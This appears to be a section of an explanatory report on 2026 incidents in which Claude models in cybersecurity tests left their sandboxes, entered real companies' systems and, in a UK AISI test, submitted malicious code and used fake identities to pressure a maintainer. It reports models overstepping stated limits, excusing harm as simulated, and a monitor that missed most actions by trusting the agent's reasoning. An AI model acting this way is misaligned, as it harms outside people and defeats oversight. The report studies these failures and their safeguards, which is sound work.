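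On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a sealed test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic began checking its own tests two days later and had found three incidents by the next day. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, these involved six of the 141,006 runs the company reviewed. In August, while collecting records for an outside review, Anthropic found a batch its search had missed, which included a fourth incident that had occurred in January. It then scanned about 481 million records, including many from training, and found nothing else as serious.

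| Model | Runs | What it did | How it described the target in its reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Took data from a real company whose name resembled the fictional target's | Real, but usually as part of the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Simulated |
| An internal research model | 1 | Broke into an unrelated organisation's system | Simulated, until it recognised a real company and stopped |
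| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Broke into an outside system and read one person's personal information | Part of the exercise |

Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500, but this is not a failure rate, because some of the models may never have had a connection and others may have noticed one and stopped. Anthropic was looking for runs that had gone wrong, so the incidents cannot be used to estimate how often a model behaves well after being told something false. All seven runs used tests built by the same partner, and four of them repeated a single test.

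### How Anthropic's explanation changed

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to a failure of the test setup than a failure of alignment (the models' tendency to act as intended). Anthropic had told the models there was no internet access, and cybersecurity tests often contain realistic details, so a realistic target is not clear evidence that a model has left the exercise. Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped on its own.

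The July account already contained evidence against this view. In all four runs, Opus 4.7 recognised that the system was real and carried on. Mythos 5 wrote early in its run that publishing its software on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then decided it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026, which was the correct year.

By August 31, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed the setup and two faults in the models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on September 9, calls these faults biased reasoning and recklessness. Biased reasoning means interpreting evidence selectively to justify what the model is doing, and recklessness means continuing to try to complete a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic also wrote that in July it should not have drawn such strong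 conclusions about the models' beliefs from what they said they believed.

This is still a company's assessment of its own models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, has agreed to investigate the incidents with access to Anthropic's staff and further records, but had not published its findings by early December 2026. METR's separate October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied only on the company's own risk report.

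### Being given a false belief and failing to revise it

Suppose Anthropic's statement makes a model 99.9% sure that it is in a simulation, and each clue it then finds is three times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. The odds in favour of a simulation start at 999 to 1 and fall by a factor of three with each independent clue. After seven clues, the probability of a simulation is 31%. A model given a false statement can therefore still discover the truth, but later. But if the model treats every clue as a sign of a very good simulation, the odds never change. The model was responsible for failing to revise its starting belief, although Anthropic was responsible for that belief.

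Recklessness is another fault, because a cautious agent would stop well before it was convinced that its target was real. When researchers paused the Mythos 5 record and asked for the chance that the target was real, the model answered 5%. That is already too high to continue, given the stakes in the first section's example. When asked why it was continuing, the model lowered its estimate to 2% or less.

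Anthropic measured the bias by showing separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of output from the incident on its own. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be evidence of a real system, while the model had clearly described only about 1% of them that way during the incident. Part of this gap is expected because the copies saw the outputs without the earlier context, and a model that has been told there is no internet should need more convincing. The comparison therefore does not separate the effect of the false statement from the model's own bias.

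### Rerunning the incidents with edited evidence

Anthropic investigated what was driving the models' actions by changing the evidence they saw and rerunning them from chosen points in the original records. When a rerun lasted several steps, another Claude model simulated the responses of outside systems. A language model judged whether the harmful behaviour continued. The rates below are comparable within each model but not between models, because the actions and the length of the reruns differed.

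| Model | Change to the record | Reruns in which it continued |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | None | about 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Stronger signs of the real internet | about 45% |
| Mythos 5 | A line stating that the system was on the public internet | 0% |
| Opus 4.7 | None | 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the target was an established business | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the target forbidding access | 23% |
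| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |
| Research model | None | 94.5% |
| Research model | The company's name replaced with a fictional one | 100% |
| Research model | Its reasoning made to begin by stating that the target was real | 0% |

The second row is the best evidence that the false belief was not the only cause. When there were stronger signs that the internet was real, the share of reruns in which Mythos 5 wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead as often as before. Only an unambiguous statement stopped it, and even then it looked for a simulated way to carry out the same plan in 22% of reruns.

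Opus 4.7 knew the company was real but had a different false belief, that the company had agreed to take part, although nobody had told it so. Its behaviour therefore changed in response to evidence about permission but not evidence about whether the company was real. When researchers asked who had authorised the attack, it always conceded that it had no permission.

The July account reported that the research model stopped after recognising a real company. That result is less encouraging in light of later reruns. When Anthropic restarted the model from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

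Models also seemed to continue partly because they had already started. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns after reading it.

Permission to quit helped. When Anthropic told the research model that it could end a broken task without penalty, it always did so within four turns of losing its original target. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to quit eight times during its incident, but the command did not work. In this report's terms, these models needed a working fallback policy, and the test did not provide one.

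In July, Anthropic considered it possible that a truthful prompt would have prevented the incidents. The reruns cannot test this because they began partway through, after the models had read the false statement and, in most cases, acted on it. They show only how the models responded to later evidence.

### New runs on a simulated internet

A second experiment ran models from the beginning of new simulated exercises, rather than rerunning the original incident. The only solution to each exercise lay outside the stated limits. Anthropic counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as planting malicious software, deceiving a person or breaking into an outside system. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, two newer models.

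These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour. In every harmful run, the model correctly treated the situation as fake in some way. The experiment shows that Mythos 5 would ignore a stated limit when it thought nothing was real. It is weaker evidence about what a model would do if it had good reason to think the harm was real.

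Training may have encouraged this way of thinking. Many of Anthropic's training tasks take place in simulations, so its models may lean towards assuming a simulation when unsure. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, Mythos 5 excused reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated. They were, so nothing in those episodes showed that the same excuse could be false elsewhere. Anthropic did not find a definite root cause, but a version of the model trained on more tasks designed to teach appropriate limits scored 2.8 for biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released version, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better.

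### A test in which internet access was intended

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation, had a similar incident in July without making the same false statement. It had given the models internet access so that they could download tools. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models, in 10 of which a model took unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of those 10 runs to Mythos 5, which had 43 runs in total. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

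The setup contributed to the misbehavior here too. UK AISI had not told the models to keep away from outside systems, and an error in some prompts made the task look impossible within its limits. But Mythos 5 also misbehaved in some runs where it had everything it needed to solve the task as intended.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Mythos 5 often described the maintainer as simulated, although no one had told it this. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent from a file that any person using an AI coding assistant might have. Across all the models they tested, every clearly invalid argument they found supported the conclusion that the situation was simulated. If the models had merely been confused, some of their errors should have supported the opposite conclusion.

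The researchers then restarted the task from an edited summary of the model's earlier work. Once they had added about four pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise, Mythos 5 usually acknowledged, when asked, that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. With 16 pieces, it still attacked in every run. When the summary also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

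Anthropic had stopped Mythos 5 with a single line, but UK AISI's 16 pieces of evidence failed to stop the model here. This may be because Anthropic put its line in the latest output the model had read, while UK AISI's evidence was in a summary of past work. The reminder about scope also lost much of its effect within three turns.

UK AISI also ran 100 new simulated scenarios and measured how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

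| Model | Severely harmful action, Anthropic's exercises | Attempted delivery of malicious code, UK AISI's scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |

Mythos 5 did by far the worst of the three models in both tests, but the results differ on how safe the newer models are. UK AISI counted a narrower kind of harm, and Anthropic's auditor pushed the models towards misbehaving. The newer models also suspected more often that UK AISI was testing their alignment, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether these models were safer or just better at recognising a test.

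### Limits that do not depend on the model's beliefs

The false belief could also mislead a safeguard. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads records after a run, and it flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the original incident because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that everything was simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. A monitor that accepts the agent's account of its surroundings adds little protection because it makes the same mistake as the agent.

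Auto mode, the classifier in Claude Code, was not active in these tests. It would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's, possibly because its run looked much like an ordinary exercise.

Anthropic now asks outside testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If someone misconfigures the network, the old wording wrongly implies that any access the model finds is allowed, while the new wording still forbids it. In the experiments, explicit prohibitions usually stopped the models, but not always, and they could lose their effect within a few turns. Anthropic therefore also asks testers to check that the sandbox is closed before each test, monitor the run, and end it if the model goes outside its limits. UK AISI has tightened its control of internet access and added live monitoring.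 Its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) concludes that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.
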